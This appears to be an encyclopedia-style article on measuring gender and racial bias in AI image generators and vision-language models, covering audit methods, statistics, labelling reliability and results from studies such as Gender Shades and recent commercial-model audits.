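# Gender and racial bias in image generation and image interpretation by AI models

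## What are multimodal models, and what does bias mean in them?

A multimodal model is an AI model that handles more than one kind of data, most often text and images. A text-to-image model, or image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, DALL-E or Midjourney, makes a picture from a written prompt. A vision-language model (VLM) takes in images and relates them to text by matching them with captions, describing them or answering questions about them. Both kinds learn from very large collections of images and captions, many of them gathered from the web.

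Image generators asked for an engineer tend to draw men, and software that examines faces can make far more mistakes on dark-skinned women than on light-skinned men. People call both findings "bias", but they are different problems and need different tests.

### From prompt to picture

Most current image generators have the same three main parts, according to a survey by Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*. The prompt goes first to a text encoder, which converts it into lists of numbers called embeddings. Phrases with related meanings get similar numbers. Developers usually use an encoder already trained on web-scale data and leave it unchanged. If that encoder places "doctor" closer to "man" than to "woman", the image is skewed toward showing a man before the model starts to generate it.

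A second network produces the image by removing noise. During training, developers add random noise to real images and train the network to predict that noise from the noisy image and its caption. To generate a new image, the program starts with pure noise, which looks like television static. The network uses the prompt to estimate what noise to remove, the program subtracts some of it, and the cycle repeats until an image is left. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, used 30 such steps per image. Some newer models use flow matching, in which the network learns a direct path from noise to image, but they also start from random noise.

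To save computation, many models do all this on a compressed version of the image, which the third part, a decoder, expands at the end. Reasoning from this design, Smith and colleagues suspect that the compression adds its own bias, because it may discard details that are rare in the training images, such as particular skin tones.

The starting noise comes from a random seed, which is a number. The program produces the same picture again if the model, prompt, settings and seed are all the same, but changing the seed produces a different engineer, who may be of a different gender. Each prompt therefore has a distribution of possible pictures, and each seed draws one of them, so a single picture of a male engineer is weak evidence of bias. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, made 500 images for every combination of job and prompt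 to estimate the share of women.

Commercial products can rewrite a user's prompt before it reaches the image model. Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, noticed that OpenAI's DALL-E 3 rewrote their prompts, expanding "A Doctor" into a long description of a South Asian woman in a well-lit clinic. An audit of such a product measures the combined effect of the model and the rewriting.

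### From picture to words

CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, is the simplest VLM to understand. It has one encoder for images and one for text, and both produce vectors (lists of numbers) of the same length. Training adjusts the encoders so that each image's vector points in nearly the same direction as its own caption's vector and away from those of other captions.

Anyone can then use CLIP as a classifier by writing the possible answers as captions. Given a portrait and the captions "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man", CLIP yields a similarity score *s* for each. A standard formula then gives caption *i* a probability of exp(*s*ᵢ/τ) divided by the sum of exp(*s*ⱼ/τ) over all the captions, where τ is a constant that controls how sharply the formula favours the best match. The probabilities add up to one across the captions supplied, so CLIP cannot return "impossible to tell"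 unless someone writes a caption for it.

Seshadri and colleagues labelled their images this way, and kept only those where CLIP gave one gender a probability of at least 0.9. They measured perceived gender, the category that a person or program assigns from appearance. A real person may identify differently, and a generated face has no gender identity to check the label against. The versions of Stable Diffusion they tested also use CLIP's text encoder to process prompts, so the labelling tool and the models being tested shared a component.

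In chat models that accept images, an image encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors, and a language model processes these alongside the words of the user's question to produce an answer in ordinary text. In *Colorism in Multimodal AI*, Maurya, Shukla and Panat (2026) gave chat models two images at a time, a ten-step chart of skin tones and a photograph of a person, with a written instruction to pick the matching step. The models usually returned a number from 1 to 10, but sometimes they refused or returned something unusable. Chat models normally choose their words with some randomness, so, like image generators, they have a distribution of outputs for one input. For this reason, the researchers ran the whole set of photographs three times.

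### Four things called bias

Smith and colleagues list six types of bias in image generators alone. They also criticize researchers for confusing "bias", a measured difference, with "fairness", a standard for what that difference should be. Four meanings of bias cover most of the research on both kinds of model.

A group is under-represented when its share of a model's results is lower than some reference share. Gupta and Brown asked Stable Diffusion XL, released in 2023, for images of hair stylists. They used neutral prompts, which name a person or job without stating gender or race. Women made up 31% of the results, compared with 92% of hair stylists in the United States.

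A stereotyped association links a group to a role, a trait or a setting. Maurya and colleagues asked three commercial generators for identity-card portraits of people in 210 occupations, varying only whether the person came from a "high" or a "low" income family. The people in the high-income portraits had lighter skin, although the prompts did not mention skin or race. Stereotyping and under-representation often occur together, but not always. For example, Stable Diffusion XL drew hair stylists mostly as men, although the usual stereotype of a hair stylist is a woman.

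Unequal accuracy means a model performs a task worse for one group than for another. A classifier may misclassify women's faces more often than men's. A generator may follow prompts about women less accurately, such as by showing a nurse when the user asked for a woman doctor.

The last meaning is different treatment of people who are otherwise identical. To test for it, a researcher makes counterfactual images, which differ only in the perceived gender or race of the person shown, and asks the model the same question about each. For example, a VLM might recommend a lower salary whenever the face in an otherwise unchanged portrait looks Black. Comparing the answers would reveal this bias, but a test of accuracy would miss it because a portrait has no correct salary.

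### Two kinds of harm

A measured difference can become harmful in several ways, which *Back to the Communities* (2025) separates using a scheme by Shelby and colleagues. One is representational harm, which lies in how a system portrays a group or in its failure to portray the group at all. Smith and colleagues cite a case in which the prompt "a person stealing" produced dark-skinned figures. The pictures linked crime to a racialised appearance that the user had not asked for, which is a representational harm even though nobody lost a job or a loan because of them.

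Allocative harm occurs when a system influences who gets something of value, such as work or welfare benefits, and excludes a group. If an employer used a VLM to screen application photographs and it scored women lower, the harm would be the interviews women did not get.

The same biased output can lead to either harm, depending on how it is used. If an image generator tends to draw criminals with dark skin, its images can do different harm in an illustration than in a police investigation. In *Context Matters*, Luna, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore treat each harm as a hypothesis about a particular use, and do not infer real-world harm from a bias score alone. That seems right, because a score describes the model's output, and showing that anyone was worse off requires separate evidence about how people used that output.

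### What is a skew measured against?

To call women under-represented, an auditor needs a benchmark for adequate representation. Audits use different benchmarks, and the choice can determine whether a result counts as under-representation. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, for example, women made up 10% of the engineers in images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Yardstick | Women's share | Generated images compared with it |
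|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of women and men | 50% | 40 points lower |
| All employed people in the US, 2026 | 47% | 37 points lower |
| Training images with "engineer" in the caption | 25% | 15 points lower |
| Engineers in the US workforce, 2023 | 16% | 6 points lower |
| The same training images, only where the caption names no gender | 10% | no difference |

The workforce share of engineers is the figure Gupta and Brown use. The 47% comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Force Statistics from the Current Population Survey* and stands in for the general population. The two training-data rows refer to LAION, a family of public datasets of captioned web images used to train Stable Diffusion. Captions often mention gender when it is unexpected, as in "female mechanic", so excluding captions that mention gender changes the comparison.

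Two of these comparisons have similar names in the literature. The workforce gap is the share of women in the images of a job minus their share among people who do it, here 10 − 16 = −6 points. Training-data amplification is how much the model's skew exceeds the skew of its training images. Seshadri and colleagues compute it from distances to an even split, which gives |10 − 50| − |25 − 50| = 15 points with all the captions and zero with the gender-free ones. Gupta and Brown call their workforce gap an "amplification gap", but it involves no training data.

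For some jobs, the direction of the bias depends on the baseline used for comparison. Three older versions of Stable Diffusion drew between 12% and 20% of pilots as women. That is far below an equal split but above the actual share of American pilots who are women, which is 9%.

There is also no single indisputable figure for the share of women in an occupation. For pilots, Hammad and Sowah used 5.8% as their comparison, from a survey by an association of women airline pilots. A figure for cleaners is harder to choose because American statistics count janitors, about 29% of whom are women, separately from maids and housekeepers, about 89% of whom are women. Gupta and Brown had to settle on a weighted average of 46%.

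The two yardsticks, equal shares and real-world shares, differ more for race than for gender. An even split between women and men is close to the real mix, but an even split among racial groups wouldn't match any country's population. In the third quarter of 2026, about 73% of employed people in the United States were White, 13% Black and 8% Asian. A generator that drew these three groups equally often would meet the equal-shares yardstick but show far fewer White workers, and far more Black and Asian workers, than the US workforce has.

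Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, conclude that researchers should state their target, since no single target suits every purpose. Stating a target doesn't settle how close results must come to it, and Smith and colleagues found that most audits measure the distance without saying how much is acceptable. One audit in their survey applied a 5% band around American workforce shares, and only 8 of 43 occupations fell inside it.

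### Gender Shades and the first audits

Tests of accuracy avoid much of this argument because each output can be compared with a correct answer. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the audit that set the pattern for later work, tested the accuracy of commercial programs that labeled photographs of faces "male" or "female".

In two existing test sets that the researchers checked, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin, so a good overall score could hide poor results for people with darker skin. They therefore built a new set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments ranked high for their share of women, and the countries span a wide range of skin tones. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type using the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-step medical classification.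 The researchers counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. They assigned gender from names, titles and appearance, using only two categories because the programs offered only two.

In April and May 2017, they tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on the same portraits. The table shows the share of faces in each group that each product misclassified.

| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
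|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Splitting the results by both gender and skin type showed differences that splitting by only one would have obscured. Face++ did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men, but failed on a third of darker-skinned women.

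Image quality could not fully account for the pattern. Some of the African parliaments published lower-quality portraits, so Buolamwini and Gebru checked the South African subset, which had good resolution and the widest spread of skin types. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker women in that subset and no one from the other three groups. Buolamwini and Gebru were more cautious about the cause, and allowed that darker skin might go along with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were scarce in the training data.

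A year later, Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test to see whether publicly naming the companies had made a difference. All three had released new versions within seven months of the original audit, and their error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, though IBM still misclassified about one in six. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women, roughly the same as the named companies in 2017. This suggests that the publicity worked, although without 2017 results for Amazon and Kairos, it is unknown how much they had improved.

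## How is bias in generated images measured?

Auditors measure bias in an image generator by estimating what share of its pictures show each group and comparing that share with a benchmark. They use many pictures because a generated picture of a scientist, unlike the portraits in *Gender Shades*, doesn't show a real person, so no single picture can get the scientist's gender wrong.

### A worked example

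An audit starts with the choice of prompts, and it needs more than one wording because the wording can change the result. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 for pictures of "a human being" and of "someone". About 99% of the images for "a human being" looked male, compared with 28% for "someone". Gupta and Brown used five wordings for every job, including "a headshot of a scientist" and "a person working as a scientist".

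The next step is to generate many images. Gupta and Brown made 20 from each wording, which gave 100 per job for each model, and they reused the same 20 random seeds for every job. They then labelled each image by perceived gender, using a program. Suppose that 90 of the 100 scientists look like men. Two numbers follow:

- Stereotype score = |men's share − 50| = |90 − 50| = 40
- Workforce gap = women's share of the images − women's share of the workforce = 10 − 48 = −38 points

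The stereotype score runs from 0 to 50 and ignores direction, so 90 women in 100 images score 40, the same as 90 men. When auditors average the score over several jobs, a model that draws only male engineers and only female nurses gets 50, the worst possible average, even if half the people in its pictures are women.

As with cleaners, the American workforce figure for scientists, 48% women, combines different jobs. Women make up about 20% of physicists but about 75% of psychologists. If the pictures look like physicists, a fairer gap might be −10 points. The Bureau of Labor Statistics does not publish gender shares for occupations with fewer than 50,000 workers, so in *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), three of the eleven occupations that Midjourney drew as women had no workforce figure to compare with.

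### How many images are enough?

Another 100 images of scientists would probably not contain exactly 90 men. The usual 95% margin of error for a share *p* in *n* images is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). It is widest when the true split is even.

| Number of images | Margin if 50% are men | Margin if 90% are men |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±21.9 points | ±13.1 points |
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±5.9 points |
| 400 | ±4.9 points | ±2.9 points |
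| 2,000 | ±2.2 points | ±1.3 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many images. In the example, women's share is 10%, give or take 5.9 points, so the workforce gap is between −44 and −32 points. With 20 images, the formula is only a rough guide. If 90% of them show men, it gives an upper limit above 100%.

Small samples also affect comparisons between prompts. Gupta and Brown found that the share of men varied across their five wordings with an average standard deviation of 10 to 13 percentage points, depending on the model. But with 20 images per wording, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11 points for a job where a model shows men half the time, so part of the variation they found is noise.

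A significance test calculates how often chance would produce a result at least as lopsided as the one observed. If a generator chose each scientist's gender by tossing a fair coin, it would draw 12 or more men out of 20 about a quarter of the time, so that result would be poor evidence of bias. It would draw 90 or more men out of 100 about once in 65 quadrillion attempts.

Running many tests produces false alarms. If a model is unbiased for 20 jobs, an auditor who tests each one at the usual 5% threshold should expect one to look biased. Gupta and Brown therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected proportion of false alarms among statistically significant results. They also reported effect sizes, because even a small difference is significant in a large enough sample. Two of their models drew men in 77% and 81% of 2,000 images each, a significant difference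 with an effect size of only 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

None of these statistics can detect a mistake that the labeller makes consistently.

### How reliable are the labels?

Most audits depend on labelling the people in the images. Luna and colleagues catalogued 38 ways of measuring gender bias in generated images, and 28 of them begin by assigning a gender to the person shown. The labeller may be a face classifier such as DeepFace or FairFace, a more general vision-language model, or a human.

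*Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared gender labels from seven automatic tools with human labels on 6,000 generated images. The two human annotators could not assign a gender to about 12% of the images, usually because these showed several people, nobody, or no visible face, but CLIP still gave those images a gender label.

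Discarding doubtful images can make the measurement of bias less accurate. One of the seven labellers kept an image only if CLIP gave one gender a probability of at least 90%, the rule that Seshadri and colleagues used. It was right about 98% of the images it kept, but it discarded 81% of the usable ones. Discarding so many images led it to overstate the bias of one generator, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, by 27% and to rank it second most biased of three models instead of least biased. Lyu and colleagues came within about 1% of the human result by using separate programs to remove images without one clear face, then labelling the rest with CLIP.

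All seven labellers got women's gender wrong more often than men's. FairFace correctly labelled 99% of the men and 88% of the women, while Face++ correctly labelled 98% and 77%. Those error rates would hardly change the scientist example, which contains few women. But if a generator drew 90 women among 100 nurses, Face++ would label only about 70 of the nurses as women. These errors can make a model seem to under-represent women in jobs where it draws many of them.

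An auditor who knows a labeller's error rates can correct for them. If the labeller recognises a fraction *a* of women and mistakes a fraction *b* of men for women, the true share of women is (measured share − *b*)/(*a* − *b*). *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (2023) developed a correction of this kind, called CLEAM. Such corrections work only if the error rates were measured on images like those in the audit, and few audits check this thoroughly. Gupta and Brown had one person check 50 of DeepFace's labels, of which 48 were right. With a sample that small, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 14%.

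Tests of race labels give less consistent results. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tested three labellers on images whose prompts stated race and gender, such as "a group of three Black women". FairFace and CLIP matched the stated race 95–96% of the time, and DeepFace 88%. In *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026), which used a different set of images, CLIP had trouble labelling race while FairFace did well. Prompts that name a race may also make the test easier, because a generator asked for a Black woman is likely to draw someone most viewers would readily label as a Black woman.

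People often disagree about the race of a person in an image. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, trained a classifier to label people in 400 million web images and had two annotators check 648 of them. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement). Zero means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For race and ethnicity, kappa was 0.654 between the two annotators and averaged 0.638 between an annotator and the classifier. If the seven groups they used were equally common, a kappa of 0.65 would mean agreeing on about 70% of images.

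The classifier thus agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with each other, but this does not make its labels accurate, because there is no way to tell from a photograph who is right when two people disagree about a stranger's race. Most of the confusion was between White, Latino and Middle Eastern, and between East Asian and Southeast Asian. If an audit reports that the share of Latino people in a model's images rose from 4% to 8%, the labeller may only have drawn the line between Latino and White differently. Agreement may be lower on ordinary images, because Girrbach and colleagues picked theirs using the classifier's own labels, which they say raised agreement.

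Gender was easier to classify. The classifier's labels differed from the annotators' only on whether an image showed enough to tell gender, or showed a mixed group, never on male versus female. The classifier sometimes assigned a gender based on clothing when most of the person was hidden.

Labeling errors are unlikely to explain very large skews. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) found that between 23% and 81% of a model's faces would have to be a different race for the model to match the reference population. To produce a gap that large, FairFace would have to mislabel faces on a similar scale, and mostly in one direction. A five-point difference between two models could still be due to labeling errors.

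Auditors also increasingly use chat models as judges, partly because the models can rate more than faces. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), the ratings of two such models correlated with human ratings at 0.84 for race, gender, age and profession, but at only 0.51 and 0.60 for less visible categories. Both models gave a rating of 4 to one picture of a woman in a home office with hunting trophies, while people gave it an average of 0.42. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) compared model judges with three human raters per image on 1,000 edited portraits. The models found the same main differences between racial groups as the human raters did, which supports using them to compare groups but not to judge a single picture.

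### Measuring skin tone

Some auditors measure skin colour instead of, or as well as, assigning a race. The two methods can give different results. In Balestri's study, DeepFace labelled 96% of the people generated by Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image as white, but those generated for the prompt "a person" had an average skin tone of 5.1 on a scale from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest).

The Monk scale has ten reference colours meant to cover the world's range of skin tones. The older, six-step Fitzpatrick scale, used in *Gender Shades*, began as a description of how skin reacts to sunlight, mostly in white people, and it separates darker tones poorly. Its types are ranks rather than quantities, so Balestri reports how many images fall into each type instead of an average type.

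Generators like warm, cinematic lighting, which makes skin look darker in the raw pixels. According to experiments that Balestri cites, lighting, camera and background can shift a reading by more than one step on the Monk scale. Balestri's method tries to correct for this:

1. Even out extreme contrast in lightness, then blend the result half and half with the original image.
2. Treat the brightest pixels in the background as white, and adjust the colours of the whole image to match. Leaving the face out of this step stops a warm skin tone from being mistaken for warm light.
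3. Locate 468 points on the face and keep only the skin, without eyes, eyebrows, nostrils or lips.
4. Sort the skin pixels into four groups of similar colour, and average the largest groups until they cover at least 36% of the skin. This reduces the effect of glare and deep shadow.
5. Find the nearest reference colour on each scale, using a colour system in which distances approximate the differences that people see.

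Step 2 may fail if nothing in the background should be white, as in a scene at sunset. Make-up is a harder problem, because blush and contouring cover the skin that the method measures. Balestri's audit measured women's skin as darker than men's, and Balestri suspects that make-up is part of the reason. Researchers can't remove the make-up to check, because a generated person has no skin underneath it.

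### Comparing images without labelling people

In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) objected to assigning gender and ethnicity from appearance, so they compared images without doing so. They wrote 68 prompts that combined 17 descriptions of ethnicity with four of gender ("man", "woman", "non-binary person" and the unspecified "person"). They used these prompts to collect 2,040 images of people at work from three generators. A vision-language model turned each image into a vector, and a clustering program used the vectors to sort the images into 24 groups of similar images.

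They then generated images for 146 professions and assigned each image to the cluster it most resembled, so nobody had to judge the race or gender of the person shown. One cluster, made up mainly of images from prompts that mentioned White men or stated no gender, received 40% of the profession images.

The approach also handles gender and ethnicity together, but it still relies partly on categories. To compare their results with workforce statistics, Luccioni and colleagues had to identify the clusters where the words "woman" or "Black" were prominent in the original prompts. The clusters also reflect how the generators depict people described by those words, including stereotypes, and what the vision-language model treats as similar.

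### Developer access and consumer products

Balestri used both generators through an application programming interface (API), which software developers use to send requests to a model. This makes it practical to request 400 images for each prompt, but someone typing the same prompt into a consumer app may get images of different people, because the app can rewrite the prompt, filter the results or take account of earlier messages.

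Researchers who test a model through an API may also not know how their prompts are changed. Luccioni and colleagues could not tell whether OpenAI was adding words to their DALL-E 2 prompts, or whether they were using the same model from one day to the next. In July 2022, OpenAI had announced a new technique for making the results more diverse, but it gave researchers no way to switch it off. Results from an API therefore describe one service over one period, and Balestri gives the date of the versions tested as 28 January 2026.

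Auditors have much more control when they run an open model on their own computers, but their settings may not match how people use it. Gupta and Brown, for example, kept the default settings, while many users of Stable Diffusion add a "negative prompt", a list of things to avoid such as "blurry", which can change who appears in the images.

### Choosing among the metrics

*T2I-BiasBench* (Jaiswal, Arjaria and colleagues, 2026) combines thirteen metrics in one test. A chat model writes a caption for each image, and a program searches the captions for words that indicate gender, ethnicity and other features. For the 100 scientists, the table gives the metrics that can be calculated from the gender split alone.

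| Metric | What it measures | 90 men, 10 women |
|---|---|---|
| Representation parity | Each group's share of the images | 0.90 and 0.10 |
| Parity difference | Gap between two groups' shares | 0.80 |
| Bias amplification | Sum of every group's distance from an equal share | 0.80 |
| Shannon entropy | Evenness, from 0 (one group) to 1 (equal shares) | 0.47 |
| KL divergence | Distance from equal shares, on a logarithmic scale | 0.53 |
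| Contextual association score | Stereotyped words as a fraction of stereotyped and "diverse" words | – |
| Composite bias score | Average of parity difference, 1 − entropy and the association score | – |
| Vendi score | Variety in the wording of the captions | – |
| CLIP proxy score | Similarity of caption and prompt | – |
| Hallucination score | Share of captions with content that doesn't fit the prompt | – |
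| Grounded missing rate | Share of captions lacking something the prompt names | – |
| Implicit element missing rate | Share of captions lacking something the prompt implies | – |
| Cultural accuracy ratio | Share of Indian festival images with a correct cultural marker | – |

When there are only two groups, the first five of the thirteen metrics can all be calculated from the share of men, so they are not independent evidence.

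"Bias amplification" is also a misleading name for this score. Jaiswal and colleagues interpret a score above 1 as a sign that a model exaggerates the bias in its training data, but their formula compares the images with an even split and uses no training data. The maximum score depends on the number of categories. It is 1 for two categories, 1.33 for three and 1.67 for six, so a model that drew only men could not score above 1 if the only labels were "male" and "female".

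The composite score can also mislead. For "a doctor performing surgery", Stable Diffusion 1.5 got 0.06, the best result in the study, largely because masks and gowns hid the person's gender in 42% of its images. Gemini 2.5 Flash drew only women and got 1.00, the worst possible score, because the composite counts a skew toward women the same as a skew toward men. The Gemini score is also based on only 15 images.

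Luna and colleagues choose metrics based on what someone wants to use the images for. At FAccT 2026, a conference on fairness in computing, they proposed short audit templates called THUMB cards. Each card describes a use, how gender bias might appear in it, which harms could follow, and which metrics would test for them. It covers five possible harms: leaving a group out, stereotyping it, degrading it, serving it less well, and influencing decisions about its members.

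There are three kinds of metrics. Some count the predicted genders of the people shown, for example in images of scientists. Others compare vectors that represent the images, for example to see whether images of "a person" are closer to images of men or of women. The third kind tests what happens when the images are given to another program or shown to a viewer, such as whether a safety filter flags pictures of women as sexual more often than pictures of men.

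Luna and colleagues wrote three example cards, matched to risk levels in the European Union's AI Act. The high-risk example is police sketches, for which they recommend all three families of metrics, repeated tests under different seeds and wordings, and a record of the labeller's known faults. For classroom illustrations, a simple count of men and women may be enough at first. Public health and media images fall in between. The cards set no threshold for an acceptable result, and the team has not yet tested them with auditors or developers.

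## Whom do image generators draw when the prompt leaves gender and race open?

Most image generators draw more men than women when a prompt leaves gender open, unless the prompt mentions something people associate with women, such as nursing or looking after a baby. Most also draw mainly white people. But one of Google's models draws a woman more than nine times out of ten when asked simply for "a person" or "someone", and a model from the Chinese company Alibaba draws people in most jobs as East Asian.

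### The first large audits

Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 reached the public in 2022, and researchers soon began testing whom they drew. In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) tried ordinary prompts that named a trait, an occupation or an object, and found stereotypes whether or not the prompt mentioned a person's identity. OpenAI had said that DALL-E had guardrails against such biases, but a policy brief on the research, Stanford HAI's *Demographic Stereotypes* (2023), describes DALL-E's biases as substantial, though often less straightforward than Stable Diffusion's.

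To compare their image clusters with the American workforce, Luccioni and colleagues ranked their 146 jobs by the share of workers who are women and split the list into fifths. The table shows the share of each model's images that fell into clusters associated with the word "woman".

| Jobs, ranked by share of women | Women in the US workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL-E 2 |
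|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| Second fifth | 26.5% | 15.2% | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| Middle fifth | 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4% | 54.3% | 46.3% | 21.6% |
| Highest fifth | 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

In jobs done almost entirely by one gender, the share of women in Stable Diffusion 1.4's images was close to their share of the workforce, but in more mixed jobs it was 11 to 15 percentage points lower. DALL-E 2 underrepresented women in every group of jobs. In jobs that women and men do in nearly equal numbers, only 6% of its images were in the clusters associated with women.

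They did the same for race. In the fifth of jobs with the most Black workers, 22.1% of workers are Black. For these jobs, about 16% to 17% of images from the two Stable Diffusion models fell into clusters associated with the word "Black", compared with 4.5% of DALL-E 2's. DALL-E 2's share stayed between 3.4% and 5.3% in every fifth, so it varied little with the actual share of Black workers.

Some of the largest gaps were in office work. When Luccioni and colleagues had a program caption the images, the captions mentioned women less often than workforce figures would suggest, by 57 percentage points for clerks and 55 for data entry keyers. For singers and cleaners, the captions mentioned women more often than the figures would suggest. The team also tested 11 popular models that other developers had built on Stable Diffusion, and these differed in how many women and Black people they showed.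 Further training can therefore change who appears, even when the starting model is the same.

In June 2023, Bloomberg News brought the subject to a wider audience by testing Stable Diffusion. According to DeepLearning.AI's summary, *Stable Biases*, the reporters generated 300 faces for each of 14 jobs. Seven of the jobs are considered high-paying, such as lawyer and engineer, and seven low-paying, such as janitor and fast-food worker. The model drew too few women in the high-paying jobs and too many people with darker skin among low-paid workers and criminals. Marketplace's *Is AI more biased than humans?* (2023), a radio interview with the two reporters, introduced the result as proof that AI amplifies bias rather than just copying it. That claim is still repeated, but a larger audit two years later gives reason to treat it with caution.

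### Thirteen commercial models

*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested 13 commercial image generators on the same 75 prompts in July and August 2025. Contreras works for Aymara, a company that sells AI evaluation tools, and used its software to write the prompts and label the results. A third of the prompts described jobs stereotypically done by men, a third jobs stereotypically done by women, and a third jobs with no strong stereotype. Each model made one image per prompt, except that two Amazon models refused ten requests between them, which left 965 images.

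| Kind of job | Men in the US workforce | Men in the images | Workforce gap for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male-typed | 81.1% | 93.0% | −11.9 points |
| Untyped | 49.8% | 68.3% | −18.5 points |
| Female-typed | 17.0% | 22.5% | −5.5 points |

The models generally drew more men for jobs in which more men work. Across individual jobs, the share of men in the images and the share in the workforce had a correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

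Contreras also concludes that the models amplify stereotypes, drawing more men in male-typed jobs than really work in them and fewer in female-typed ones. This is right for male-typed jobs, but the models also drew too many men in female-typed jobs, where men made up 22.5% of the people in the images and 17.0% of the real workers. The paper mistakenly reports this as about 5.6 points fewer men. The difference could also easily be due to chance (p = 0.15 in Contreras's own test).

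In the table, the models drew too few women in all three groups, and the shortfall was largest in jobs with no stereotype. The same is true against worldwide labour figures, where the shortfalls range from about 3 to 16 points. This may be because the models both exaggerate stereotypes and favour men in general. In male-typed jobs, the two tendencies would add up, but the share of men starts at 81%, so it can rise by at most 19 points. In female-typed jobs, they would work in opposite directions.

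The averages also hide large differences between jobs. For one female-typed job, the share of men in the models' images was 60 percentage points higher than in the actual workforce, and for another it was 24 points lower. So the models do exaggerate the stereotype in some female-typed jobs, though not in the group as a whole.

The underlying data has weaknesses. Contreras had four language models find the labour statistics and took the median of their answers, rather than looking them up directly. The prompts are secret so that developers can't train on them, which means nobody else can repeat the test exactly. The labelling software decided only whether each person was a man, so anyone ambiguous, such as a worker with a covered face, was counted with the women. The real shortage of women would therefore be slightly worse than the table shows. This probably matters little, since a human rater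 agreed with the software on 135 of 140 images.

The models differed a lot from one another. The table shows the share of men in images from five of them.

| Model | All jobs | Male-typed | Untyped | Female-typed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recraft V3 | 73% | 100% | 96% | 24% |
| GPT Image 1 (OpenAI) | 67% | 96% | 88% | 16% |
| Imagen 4 (Google) | 52% | 96% | 44% | 16% |
| Nova Canvas (Amazon) | 49% | 64% | 44% | 38% |
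| Gen-4 (Runway) | 47% | 96% | 40% | 4% |

Gen-4 separated male-typed and female-typed jobs more sharply than any other model, though it looks almost perfectly balanced in the first column. It drew men in 24 of 25 images of male-typed jobs and in one of 25 images of female-typed jobs. It is also the only model in the audit whose images of female-typed jobs look clearly more stereotyped than the workforce, though with so few images, a result like this would occur by chance about one time in twenty.

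Nova Canvas came closest to treating all jobs alike. Contreras takes this as evidence that strong bias is a design choice and not inevitable, and suspects that Amazon rewrites prompts or filters results to get more variety. This is plausible, but the audit can't test it. The audit also doesn't show that Nova Canvas ignores stereotypes, since its share of men was still 26 points higher in male-typed jobs than in female-typed ones. That difference was not statistically significant, but with about 25 images for each group, only a very large difference would have been significant.

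### Surgeons and nurses

More images per job show individual stereotypes more clearly. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025) tested five hospital jobs on six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They asked for "a portrait of a surgeon" because "a surgeon" alone often produced an operating team. In some prompts, they added "aesthetic", "beautiful", "corporate" or "neutral" before "portrait". They generated 100 images for each combination of job, model and prompt wording, labelled all 15,000 by eye, and judged none of the people to look androgynous.

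The table gives the share of men for the plain prompt, without an adjective.

| Model | Surgeon | Cardiologist | Hospital director | Paramedic | Nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| HunyuanImage 2.1 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% | 0% |
| HiDream-I1-dev | 100% | 99% | 72% | 100% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 98% | 99% | 99% | 79% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 100% | 97% | 84% | 82% | 0% |
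| FLUX.1-dev | 17% | 90% | 20% | 4% | 0% |

The results were most extreme for nurses. The six models made 3,000 portraits of nurses, including those from prompts with adjectives, and none showed a man. The models clearly exaggerated a female stereotype, since a minority of nurses are men.

Vandewiele and colleagues cite a British figure that 17% of surgeons are women. Among the surgeons drawn by five of the models, between 0% and 2% were women, compared with 83% of those drawn by FLUX.1-dev. FLUX.1-dev also drew most paramedics and hospital directors as women, but it drew cardiologists as men, so it did not favor women in every medical job.

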